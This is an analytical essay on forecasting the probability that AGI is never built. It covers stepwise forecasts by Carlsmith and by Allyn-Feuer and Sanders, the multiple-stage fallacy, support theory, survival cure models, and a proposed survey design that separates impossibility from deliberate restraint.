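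Wood listed four things that might hold AGI up. General intelligence might be much harder than expected, researchers might all pursue the same unproductive ideas, regulators might interfere, or general intelligence might depend on "mysterious aspects of the human brain" that computer hardware cannot duplicate. Only the last of these could make AGI impossible in principle on a computer. None of the seven comments published with the question defends "never". Chris Gledhill came closest, predicting that AI would run into trouble with its training data and that legal and regulatory "drag factors" would slow it down, but these are reasons for delay. Wood selected comments for quality and did not intend the survey as an opinion poll, so some participants may well have chosen "never" without being quoted. The options also jumped from 50 years to "beyond 2200", so anyone who expected AGI in 2120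 had to choose an answer they did not believe.

### Feasibility and incentives in Carlsmith's forecast

A stepwise forecast estimates the probability of clearing each obstacle. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joseph Carlsmith (2021) used one to estimate the chance that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. The first two of his six premises concern whether anyone could build the systems he has in mind and whether anyone would.

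These systems have three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They make and carry out plans. And they understand, about as well as people do, what they could achieve by gaining power. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. His first premise is that it will become "possible and financially feasible" to build them by 2070, and he gave this 65%. His second is that, if so, there will be strong incentives to build and deploy them, and he gave this 80%. The two estimates divide the future into three parts:

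P(not feasible) = 1 − 0.65 = 35%

P(feasible, no strong incentive) = 0.65 × 0.20 = 13%

P(feasible, strong incentive) = 0.65 × 0.80 = 52%

This separates a lack of incentive from other obstacles, but the 35% still combines most of the reasons APS systems might never be built. They could be impossible, too hard or too expensive, or they could simply arrive after 2070. Carlsmith expects people to be able to build highly intelligent agents eventually, "absent catastrophe, deliberate choice, or other disruption of scientific progress". This qualification resembles Chalmers's defeaters, but Carlsmith does not attach it to the 65%, so a disaster that ended research before 2070 would also count towards the 35%.

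Carlsmith assumes strong incentives to automate advanced tasks in general, so the 13% is also not a probability that AGI would be unprofitable. His doubt is about whether the automation needs planning and strategic awareness. Translating a text or classifying a protein does not seem to require them, and specialised systems may be enough for much other work. Companies might also avoid planning systems because they are dangerous or might deserve moral consideration. Like Drexler's services, specialised systems could together amount to AGI by a performance definition, even if Carlsmith's second premise were false. His argument has no separate premise for a legal ban, which could weaken the incentives or leave them intact but stop people from acting on them.

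Carlsmith's employer, Open Philanthropy, asked for reviews of the report, and most of the reviewers gave their own estimates. Their estimates for feasibility by 2070 ranged from 10% to 90%, excluding an anonymous reviewer whose answer could be read as either above 99% or above 0.99%. Their estimates for incentives ranged from 20% to 90%. The table applies the same calculation to a few reviewers' estimates.

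| | Not feasible by 2070 | Feasible, but no strong incentive | Feasible, with strong incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 35% | 13% | 52% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 23% | 8% | 69% |
| An anonymous software engineer | 10% | 45% | 45% |
| David Thorstad | 25% | 60% | 15% |
| David Wallace | 90% | 2% | 8% |

The philosophers Thorstad and Wallace give similarly sceptical estimates in the last column, but for different reasons. Wallace doubts that anyone will be able to build the systems by 2070, while Thorstad thinks that people probably will be able to but will have little reason to do it. Readers could not have seen this disagreement if the two had been asked only whether such systems will exist.

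### Ten steps to transformative AGI

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) gave a more detailed forecast in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, written for a contest run by Open Philanthropy. The contest defined AGI as something like AI "that can quickly and affordably be trained" to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to require deployment at scale as well, and called the result transformative AGI. The contest's judges had put the probability of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%.

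"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" names ten necessary events and estimates the probability of each by 2043, given that the earlier ones have happened. The last column, calculated from those estimates, gives the probability that each event is the first not to happen.

| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Chain first breaks here |
|---|---|---|
| Invent algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 40% |
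| Invent a way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% | 36% |
| Bring running costs below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 20.2% |
| Invent cheap, good robots and produce them at scale | 60% | 1.5% |
| Massively expand production of chips and power | 46% | 1.2% |
| Avoid derailment by human regulation | 70% | 0.32% |
| Avoid delay caused by AI | 90% | 0.07% |
| Avoid derailment by wars | 70% | 0.20% |
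| Avoid derailment by pandemics | 90% | 0.05% |
| Avoid derailment by severe depressions | 95% | 0.02% |

The first five steps concern invention, cost and production, and the other five concern derailments:

Invention, cost and production: 0.60 × 0.40 × 0.16 × 0.60 × 0.46 ≈ 0.0106

Derailments: 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.377

Together: 0.0106 × 0.377 ≈ 0.004, or 0.4%

The running-cost step has the lowest probability, 16%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, and thought it 80% likely that AGI would need between a ten-thousandth of that and ten thousand times as much. They also estimated that computer hardware was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the brain, and expected it to improve at most about a hundredfold within 15 years. The 16% combines their uncertainty about how much computation AGI would need and how cost-efficient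 hardware would become. They put the risk of a severe depression delaying AGI beyond 2043 at 5%, based on a 10% chance of such a depression in 20 years and a 50% chance that it would cause that delay.

None of the ten steps is about whether AGI is possible in principle. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders write that AGI is possible and likely, and that they are investing their careers in AI. They also expect the probability to be much higher after 2043. Their 99.6% probability that transformative AGI will not arrive by 2043 is therefore compatible with a very low probability that it will never arrive.

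Much of it is also compatible with AGI arriving before 2043 under a less demanding definition. A computer that did every kind of office work for $100 an hour would fail the third step, and AGI that only has to do cognitive work doesn't need robots. Under a performance definition, the relevant estimates are the 60% for algorithms and perhaps the 40% for fast learning. Before any derailments, the probability is 60% with the first estimate alone, or 24% with both. Many forecasters would probably raise the estimate for algorithms in light of benchmark results since 2023.

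#### Why the order of the steps matters

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give derailments a combined probability of about 62% if the other five steps succeed. Derailments account for only about 0.7 percentage points of the failures in the table's last column because they are counted last, and the forecast puts a low probability on all five other steps succeeding.

If the same ten numbers were listed with the derailments first, derailments would account for about 62 points and the other steps for about 37. The total chance of failure would still be 99.6%. A proper reordering would require new estimates, because the current ones for regulation and war apply to a world where AGI is on its way, and governments would otherwise have less reason to regulate it or fight over it. Still, a world can contain both an unsolved technical problem and a ban, so whoever divides up the failures has to decide which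 to count.

The same happens with "never". In the chain used here, possibility comes first and a lasting stop comes last, so a forecaster can assign to the stop only the probability left over from the earlier links. Someone who thinks AGI is 90% likely to be impossible, and that people would certainly ban it otherwise, assigns 90% to impossibility and at most 10% to the ban. Her confidence in the ban appears only in her conditional estimate, which is a 100% chance of a ban if AGI is possible.

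### The multiple-stage fallacy

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that a product of ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". For the product to reach even 10%, the ten probabilities would need a geometric mean of about 79%. A forecaster can get a low total for nearly anything by listing enough steps and giving each an ordinary-looking probability.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named this the multiple-stage fallacy. His standard example is an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each stage, or about 2% overall, and Trump won the nomination. Yudkowsky identified three mistakes that can make such totals too low. People don't adjust the probability of each step to reflect the success of the earlier ones, they are reluctant to give any step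 a probability close to 100%, and they overlook ways of reaching the result without some of the steps.

The first mistake is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose a forecaster lists five steps. She thinks it equally likely that the whole project is easy, so that each step has a 90% chance, or hard, so that each has a 30% chance. Before anything has happened, each step looks 60% likely, and multiplying gives

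0.6⁵ ≈ 8%

But success at the first step is evidence that the project is easy. The second step should then get 75%, the third 84%, and the last two about 88% and 89%. The correct total is

0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.3⁵ ≈ 30%

The ten-step forecast in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* multiplies conditional probabilities, which is valid even when the steps are not independent. A commenter in the paper's forum discussion made a related objection, arguing that only independent probabilities can be multiplied and that some of these steps go together. For example, if AGI is cheap to run, producing enough chips for it is probably easier too. This example is a good reason to ask whether the 46% for chip production really assumes that running costs have already fallen below $25 an hour. But raising that figure to 80% would only bring the total to about 0.7%, which is still below 1%.

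Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that they did condition their estimates. In a world on track for transformative AGI, they expect people to build chip factories and power plants much faster than today. They also think disruptive regulation, war and engineered pandemics are more likely in that world, because AGI would frighten governments and rivals. This is a fair answer to the claim that they forgot to condition, and it shows that conditioning properly can lower the overall probability as well as raise it.

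Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, could not see what event the 70% for war referred to, since a war could break out and AGI could still arrive by 2043. Sanders agreed that a war would not make it impossible. The 70% therefore has to be the probability that no war delays AGI past 2043. Christiano thought that if the derailments are reasons to expect delay, the list should also include things that could speed AGI up. A list of ten things that must go right has no obvious place for these. The biggest omission is probably AI that does AI research, though Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered this and doubted that it would accelerate hardware progress much.

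Carlsmith's forecast met the same criticism. His six premises gave about a 5% chance of catastrophe, which he later raised to more than 10%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares thought 5% "much too low". He used fewer steps, with probabilities of 85% to 95%, and arrived at about 77%. He also thought it more natural to list what has to go right for humanity to survive. Carlsmith replied in the discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* that refusing to split a claim can hide how many things must be true for it to hold. He added an appendix with two other versions of the argument, one with fewer premises and one that argues for the opposite conclusion.

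Carlsmith's reply seems right, and nobody has shown how often stepwise forecasts go wrong in practice. A famous failure like Silver's proves little by itself, since events with a 2% probability do sometimes happen. A useful check, especially for "never", is to estimate the opposite outcome in steps too. If AGI requires five steps with a 60% chance each, it has an 8% chance of being built. But for AGI never to exist, every century has to pass without anyone building it. If each of the next five centuries has a 60% chance of doing so, AGI has a 92% chance of being built within 500 years. Both sets of steps look reasonable, so a forecaster who gets such different totals should distrust the individual estimates until she has made them consistent.

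#### The effect on a breakdown of "never"

If the links in the chain tend to hold or fail together, estimating each one without assuming the earlier ones makes the never-probability too high. All of the excess falls on the later links. Suppose someone sees a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, and a 90% chance that people will learn to build it if it is possible. Her unconditional probability that people will learn to build it is 81% (0.9 × 0.9). If she uses this figure for the second link by mistake, she gets:

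| | Correct | With the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 10% | 10% |
| Possible, but nobody learns how | 0.9 × 0.10 = 9% | 0.9 × 0.19 ≈ 17% |
| Total so far | 19% | 27% |

The forecaster has counted impossibility twice, the second time as a lack of know-how. The breakdown therefore makes her look mainly worried about technical difficulty, although her two doubts are nearly equal.

Forecasters can also underestimate the chance of restraint. A ban is more attractive once companies know how to build AGI, so an estimate that doesn't assume the earlier steps have succeeded may be too low. That would make both the probability that AGI is never built and the share of it due to restraint too small.

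### The effect of listing causes separately

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler described a different problem in 1994. According to their support theory, people judge the probability of a description of an event, and more detailed descriptions of the same event usually seem more likely. They wrote the judged probability of A as against B as

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s(A) is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for A. If A consists of two separate cases, A₁ and A₂, then

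s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

so listing the cases can raise the total. In one of their experiments, students estimated the probability that a randomly chosen American death was due to natural causes, and their average answer was 58%. Others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and the averages added up to 73%. Splitting unnatural causes into accidents, homicides and others raised that total from 32% to 53%.

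Splitting the total sometimes made it more accurate. More than 90% of American deaths have natural causes, so the first list brought the students closer to the truth, while the second moved them further from it. A list can remind people of causes they had forgotten, but it can also make rare ones seem common.

In the ten-step forecast, the five derailments have a combined probability of about 62%. Support theory predicts that the same two people would have given a lower figure if someone had first asked them for the chance that anything at all would derail AGI. Asking about each derailment separately would therefore make AGI look less likely, as the multiple-stage fallacy also does.

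If a researcher asks about each reason AGI might never arrive separately and adds up the answers, a longer list of reasons will probably give a higher probability of "never". If respondents instead divide a fixed total among the reasons, the total stays the same, but the kind of reason with more entries gets a larger share. Lists of obstacles to AGI, such as Wood's, tend to have more entries for practical obstacles than for impossibility, so they probably lead respondents to give impossibility less weight than they otherwise would.

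Suppose practical obstacles have a support of 3 when listed as one item, and impossibility has a support of 1. Impossibility then gets a quarter of the doubt. If the researcher splits the practical obstacles into difficulty, cost, restraint and catastrophe, each with a support of 1.5, their total rises to 6. The share for impossibility falls to a seventh, or about 14%, even though the respondent has learned nothing new about machines.

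Splitting impossibility into separate reasons as well would have the opposite effect. A researcher could list the view that computation is not enough for thought, the view that the brain uses physics no computer can simulate, and the possibility of an objection nobody has thought of yet. She could give half the respondents this longer list and the other half a single entry for impossibility, then compare the shares. Asking everyone for the total probability that AGI never arrives before showing them either list would keep the listed reasons from affecting that total.

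## How the reason behind "never" changes what the number means

Suppose Ann gives "never" a 10% chance because AGI may be impossible, while Ben gives it 10% because something may permanently stop people from building it. A simple model shows how differently they should respond to the same news. The model is only an illustration, since it assumes that the chances of success and of a permanent block stay the same every year.

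### A model of two forecasters

Let i be the probability that AGI is impossible. If it is possible, people build it at a rate of a per year, and events that block it for good, such as a lasting ban or the end of civilisation, happen at a rate of b per year. (For rates this small, a and b are almost the same as yearly probabilities.) The chance that the block comes before AGI is b/(a + b), so

P(never) = i + (1 − i) × b/(a + b)

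Ann has i = 0.10, a = 0.036 and b = 0. Ben has i = 0, a = 0.036 and b = 0.004.

Ann: 0.10 + 0.90 × 0 = 10%

Ben: 0 + 1 × 0.004/0.040 = 10%

Their dates are also similar. Ann gives AGI a 59% chance of arriving within 30 years and an 84% chance by 2100. Ben gives it 63% and 85%. In a survey that asked only for dates and a never-probability, they would appear to more or less agree.

Now suppose that 30 years pass with neither AGI nor a permanent block. Ann has to take the long failure as evidence for impossibility. If AGI is possible, the chance of still not having it after t years is e^(−at), which is about 0.34 for 30 years, so her new figure is

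0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.34) ≈ 25%

Ben's figure stays at 10%. He never doubted that AGI was possible, and with constant rates the block is still as likely to come before AGI as it was at the start.

Medical statisticians use the same calculation. In 1949 J. W. Boag proposed that treatment permanently cures some cancer patients and that the rest eventually die of the disease unless something else kills them first. *Mixture cure model methodology in survival analysis* (Maller, Resnick and colleagues, 2024) estimates from his data on 121 women with breast cancer that 30% were cured, with a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 48%. The longer a woman survives, the more likely she is to have been cured, just as Ann's doubt grows with every year without AGI. In their review of such models, Amico and Van Keilegom treat the time of the event as infinite for people who are cured. Statisticians call Ben's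 half of the model competing risks, where any of several causes could end the wait.

Boag could compare 121 patients, but there is only one history of AI research, so Ann's initial 10% has to come from judgment. Even with many patients, cure models can go wrong if follow-up is too short, because a patient who will die late looks the same as one who is cured. *Bias in Mean Survival From Fitting Cure Models With Limited Follow-Up* compares early and later data from six leukaemia trials. In four of them, the models gave a higher average survival with the early data than with the later data.

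### How fast the doubt should grow

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied this kind of reasoning to AGI for Open Philanthropy. He asked what someone should have believed in 2021 if they had learned only two things since 1956: how much effort was going into AI, and that nobody had built AGI yet. In the simplest version, each year is a trial that could produce AGI. If the chance of success in the first year was 1/X, the chance of still having no AGI after n years is

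(X − 1) / (X + n − 1)

With a first-year chance of 1/300, the chance of failing to build AGI in the 64 years to 2020 is 299/363, or about 82%. Someone who began with a 20% probability that AGI is impossible should have raised it to 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.82), or about 23%. The table gives Davidson's results for this and other first-year chances.

| Chance of AGI in the first year | "Impossible" in 2020, starting from 20% | AGI by 2036, starting from 0% | AGI by 2036, starting from 20% |
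|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 21% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| 1/300 | 23% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| 1/100 | 29% | 8.9% | 6.3% |
| 1/20 | 52% | 16% | 7.7% |
| 1/10 | 67% | 18% | 5.9% |

People who expected AGI to be easy should have been more surprised by its absence, and so should have shifted further towards thinking it impossible. In the last column, someone who began with a first-year chance of 1/10 ends up with a lower forecast for 2036 than someone who began with 1/20. Davidson thinks such large shifts are implausible, and treats this as a reason to prefer first-year chances below 1/20. That seems sensible, but it means he is partly assuming that doubt grows slowly in his preferred range.

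His "impossible" is also broader than the word suggests. He introduces this part of the model as the possibility that AGI "will never be developed", and in his final estimates he gives it extra weight to cover the view that AGI is so hard that a century of work had almost no chance of producing it. This doesn't matter for a forecast to 2036, because AGI isn't built by then in either case. But it would be wrong to quote his central weight of 10% as the probability that AGI is impossible in principle.

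Davidson's method also shows where the simple model exaggerates. Ann is certain that AGI, if possible, arrives at a rate of 3.6% a year, so she can explain 30 years of failure only by impossibility or bad luck. If she instead started with a yearly chance of 1/28 and lowered it after each failure, as Davidson does, her doubt would reach only about 19%, because she would take the failures partly as evidence that AGI is harder than she had thought. Ben's 10% would change too. Suppose he thinks it equally likely that a is 0.076, which makes "never" 5%, or 0.0227, which makes it 15%. After 30 years without AGI, he would think the slower rate more likely, and his figure would rise to about 13%.

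Both versions also leave out partial progress. If machines learned to do one job after another during those 30 years, Ann's doubt should probably shrink even though AGI had not arrived.

People are bad at this sort of updating. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, asked students to imagine looking for a letter that had an 80% chance of being in a desk with eight drawers, and to say how likely it was to be in the desk after one, four and seven drawers turned out to be empty. The correct answers are 78%, 67% and 33%. In this and similar problems, none of the 61 students gave a fully correct set of numbers. One wrote, "The probability that the letter is in the desk is 80%, and that's it!", and about a third of all the students' answers depended on the same assumption that the overall probability doesn't change.

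So someone whose probability of "never" has stayed at 10% for decades may not reason like Ben. She may doubt that AGI is possible and have forgotten to update her forecast.

### Which news should change which answer

The table shows how the model responds to four kinds of news, each taken separately.

| News | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 10% | 10% |
| Thirty years pass with neither AGI nor a permanent block | 25% | 10% |
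| The yearly risk of a permanent block halves | 10% | 5% |
| Research becomes twice as likely to succeed each year | 10% | 5% |
| Someone demonstrates that AGI is possible | 0% | 10% |

The demonstration could be a convincing proof, or an emulation of an animal's brain good enough to remove any doubt that a person's brain could be emulated too. Ann's only question was whether AGI is possible, so her probability of "never" should fall to zero. Ben would learn nothing about possibility, but he might expect governments to take a ban more seriously. If that doubled his estimate of the yearly risk of a permanent block, his probability of "never" would rise to 18%.

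Faster research makes "never" less likely for Ben because it leaves less time for something to block AGI. Ann's figure doesn't change at once, but she should now raise it more after the same number of years without AGI. With the doubled rate, 30 years without AGI would raise her figure to 49%.

### Comparing surveys

Suppose a survey panel has 20 people like Ann and 80 like Ben. Asked for an unconditional probability, they all give "never" 10%. If they have to assume in the next survey that nothing stops the research, the 20 still give 10% but the 80 give zero, and the average falls to 2%. A journalist comparing the two results would probably report that experts had become much more confident about AGI, although nobody had changed their mind.

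Two surveys can report the same probability of "never" even when their respondents disagree. If both report 10%, but only the first is conditional on nothing permanently blocking development, the people in the first survey have more doubt overall that AGI will be built, unless they see no risk of such a block. Different definitions of AGI make surveys even harder to compare.

Averages from different times can therefore be compared only if the definition of AGI and the assumptions stay the same. Even then, a stable average could hide a change in reasons, if some forecasters now think it less likely that AGI is impossible and others think it more likely that war will prevent it.

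### Restraint as the reason

A forecaster may give "never" a high probability because they expect regulation, so the forecast is not a reason to abandon regulation. Suppose Omar expects governments to agree on a lasting ban within a few years. He has the same i and a as Ben, but his b is 0.324, so he gives "never" a probability of 0.324/0.360, or 90%. If an official took this as reassurance and persuaded governments to abandon the ban, b might fall to Ben's 0.004, and the probability of "never" would fall to 10%.

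Omar's 90% isn't an argument for the ban either, because it is only about whether AGI will exist. Whether people should want a ban depends on how much good or harm AGI would do.

A 90% never-probability from someone like Ann would matter to the official differently. A ban on AGI prevents nothing if AGI is impossible, so her doubt cuts the ban's expected benefit to a tenth of what it would otherwise be, while enforcing it costs about as much. That could be a good reason to drop an expensive ban with modest benefits, but not a ban that would prevent an enormous disaster.

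Ben's b also combines bans with catastrophes, which hardly anyone wants. If a lasting ban has a rate of 0.003 and a catastrophe 0.001, they account for 7.5 and 2.5 percentage points of his 10%. Removing the risk of catastrophe would lower "never" to 7.7%, not 7.5%, because some of the cases that would have ended in catastrophe would end in a ban instead. According to Maller and colleagues, Jean d'Alembert and Daniel Bernoulli worked on a similar problem in the 1760s, when they published formulas for how much longer people would live if nobody died of smallpox but they still died of other causes.

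### Refuting "impossible" and confirming "never built"

Building AGI would refute both the claim that it is impossible and the forecast that it will never be built. A mathematician or physicist could in principle prove tomorrow that AGI is impossible, but the forecast that AGI is possible and will never be built covers every future date, so no number of years without AGI can confirm it.

For Ann, time passing without AGI is evidence for "never". On the simple model, her probability of "never" would be about 80% after a century without AGI and 99% after two, but it would never reach 100%. Ben's probability would stay the same even after two centuries without AGI.

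Doctors can get round this problem because they have seen many earlier patients die of the same disease. Maller and colleagues cite a study that used such data to estimate how long patients with different cancers must survive before doctors can consider them cured. The estimates ranged from 2.6 years for pancreatic cancer to 25.2 years for salivary gland cancer. Forecasters of AGI have no comparable data because they cannot observe other civilisations to learn how long AGI takes when it is possible.

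The model also relies on everyone noticing a permanent block when it happens. Human extinction would be permanent, but nobody would be left to score the forecast. People would easily notice a ban, but they could not easily tell whether it was permanent, since a treaty that has held for 80 years may still collapse. In practice, nobody could ever confirm Ben's forecast, though it could be proved wrong.

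### Where the distinction blurs

Few people should be as certain as Ben that AGI is possible. Falk and colleagues mention a story in which Sherlock Holmes is sure that a pearl is hidden in one of six plaster busts. If he is certain, no number of empty busts can make him doubt it. Likewise, no number of failures to build AGI can make Ben doubt that it is possible. Most forecasters presumably have several doubts at once. Someone with i = 0.05, a = 0.036 and b = 0.002 also gives "never" 10%, half for each reason. Thirty years without AGI or a block would raise her probability of "never" to 18%, while a demonstration that AGI is possible would lower it to about 5%. The model handles such cases well, as long as the forecaster can say how much each reason contributes.

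It is harder when one reason causes another. Suppose that everyone who could pay for AGI research shares Ann's beliefs and will give up for good once the probability of impossibility reaches 20%. That happens after about 23 years of failure. At the outset, the chance that AGI is possible but still unbuilt by then is

0.90 × e^(−0.036 × 22.5) ≈ 40%

Adding the original 10% for impossibility brings the probability of "never" to 50%. The other 40% covers worlds where AGI is possible but the money runs out, so it belongs under "possible but never built". Yet a proof that AGI is possible would remove the whole 50%, because it would rule out impossibility and the funders would carry on. A table of reasons could correctly list the 40% as a lack of funding, but it would leave out the doubt about whether AGI is possible, which caused the funding to stop.

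In many economic models of research, failures make investors more pessimistic until they quit. *Never-ending Search for Innovation* (Benkert and Letina, 2024) shows that the result can be quite different when there are many approaches to try. In its model, at most one approach works, each is equally likely to be the right one, and the researcher starts with the cheapest. Failures lower the probability that the innovation is feasible, but they raise the probability that each remaining approach works. If the innovation is initially 90% likely to be feasible and nine-tenths of the approaches fail, that probability drops to 47%. But the chance that the working approach is in any given untried hundredth of the original list rises from 0.9% to 4.7%.

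Benkert and Letina prove that a rational researcher who starts such a search never abandons it, but her effort shrinks towards zero as the remaining approaches become more expensive. She never tries them all, because the most expensive ones would cost more than success is worth. A feasible innovation could therefore stay undiscovered forever while somebody is still looking for it. This seems a better model of AI than one in which everybody quits, since research has resumed after every slump so far. In this model, "never" is due partly to cost and partly to difficulty, which no survey could separate precisely.

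Intractability is another borderline case. Suppose AGI is possible but would take a million years of research on average, and the yearly risk of a permanent block is one in ten thousand. The probability that AGI is never built is then 99%, all of it due to the block, because undisturbed researchers would succeed eventually. But halving the risk of a block would lower that probability only to 98%, so in practice this "never" is equivalent to impossibility. Someone convinced by the Ingenia theorem is in a similar position. It makes more sense to count such cases as "too hard", but doing so requires a limit on how long the imagined research may go on.

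Some respondents also cannot say which reason explains their number. A researcher who gives "never" 10% may just feel that nothing so ambitious is certain. If a survey makes her divide the 10% among five causes, she will supply five numbers that may mean very little, so the survey should let her answer "I don't know."

### A set of questions that would separate the reasons

The survey should begin with a fixed definition of AGI, such as any artificial system that does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as a typical skilled adult. The system need not be conscious, understand anything, be affordable or be on sale, and one working system is enough. Respondents would then answer four questions in percentages from 0 to 100. The survey should warn them, as Caviola and Saad warned their respondents, that 0.7 would count as less than 1%.

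1. **Possibility.** How likely is it that the laws of nature allow AGI to exist? How likely is it that they allow AGI on a digital computer?
2. **Feasibility.** Suppose people researched AGI for 10,000 years without interruption and with as much money as they could use. How likely is it that they would build it?
3. **Existence.** Assuming nothing, how likely is it that AGI will ever exist? (Anyone who thinks it already does should answer 100%.)
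4. **Reasons.** Divide the rest of your probability among these outcomes: AGI is impossible; it is possible but too hard; people could build it but nobody pays for it; people deliberately and permanently refrain; a catastrophe prevents it; something else does; you cannot say. If several apply, choose the earliest in the list.

The third question has no end date, so its remainder doesn't include AGI that arrives late, unlike the remainder when the Forecasting Research Institute asked about agreement before 2100. The option for "something else" has a precedent in police searches. *Cognition in the woods* (Hill, 2012) describes how police planning a search for a lost person give a probability to each area and another to the person being outside the search area.

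#### Checking the answers for coherence

The first three answers determine part of the fourth. Suppose a respondent gives 95% for possibility on any device, 90% for feasibility and 80% for existence.

| Reason | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 100 − 95 | 5% |
| Possible but too hard | 95 − 90 | 5% |
| No payer, restraint, catastrophe or something else | 90 − 80 | 10% |
| Total for "never" | 100 − 80 | 20% |

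If she then assigns 12% to "impossible" in the fourth question, at least one of her answers is wrong. Her probability for feasibility should also be no higher than her probability for possibility, and her probability for existence should be no higher than the one for feasibility unless she expects AGI to take more than 10,000 years. The survey could point out such contradictions and let her revise her answers, but researchers should keep the originals. If many people revise, the averages from earlier surveys that did not check for contradictions are probably unreliable.

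As a second check, the survey could ask a forecaster whether her probability of "never" would rise, fall or stay the same if every government permanently ruled out a ban, or if scientists proved that a computer could do all human cognitive work. If she attributes all her doubt to restraint, she should say that ruling out a ban would lower it. Asking for a direction is better than asking for a number, because 35 of the 61 students in the study by Falk and colleagues correctly sensed that the chance of finding the letter or catching the bus at all was falling, though none could calculate it.

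Asking the same people again a year later would reveal less, because on the simple model Ann's figure should rise only from 10% to 10.3% in that time, and to about 14% after ten years.

#### Checking for order effects

People who have just said that AGI is almost certainly possible may feel pressure to say that it will almost certainly exist, so a random half of respondents should answer the question about existence first. The survey should also list the reasons in random order, because a list's length and order can affect how people divide their doubt among the reasons. The rule about several reasons should then be rewritten to state their order.

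These checks need a large sample. If answers vary by about 30 percentage points from person to person, a survey of 500 people can reliably detect only order effects of about 7.5 points or more. With 67 respondents, as in the survey of digital minds, the effect would have to be about 20 points, which is more than the probability many people give to "never".
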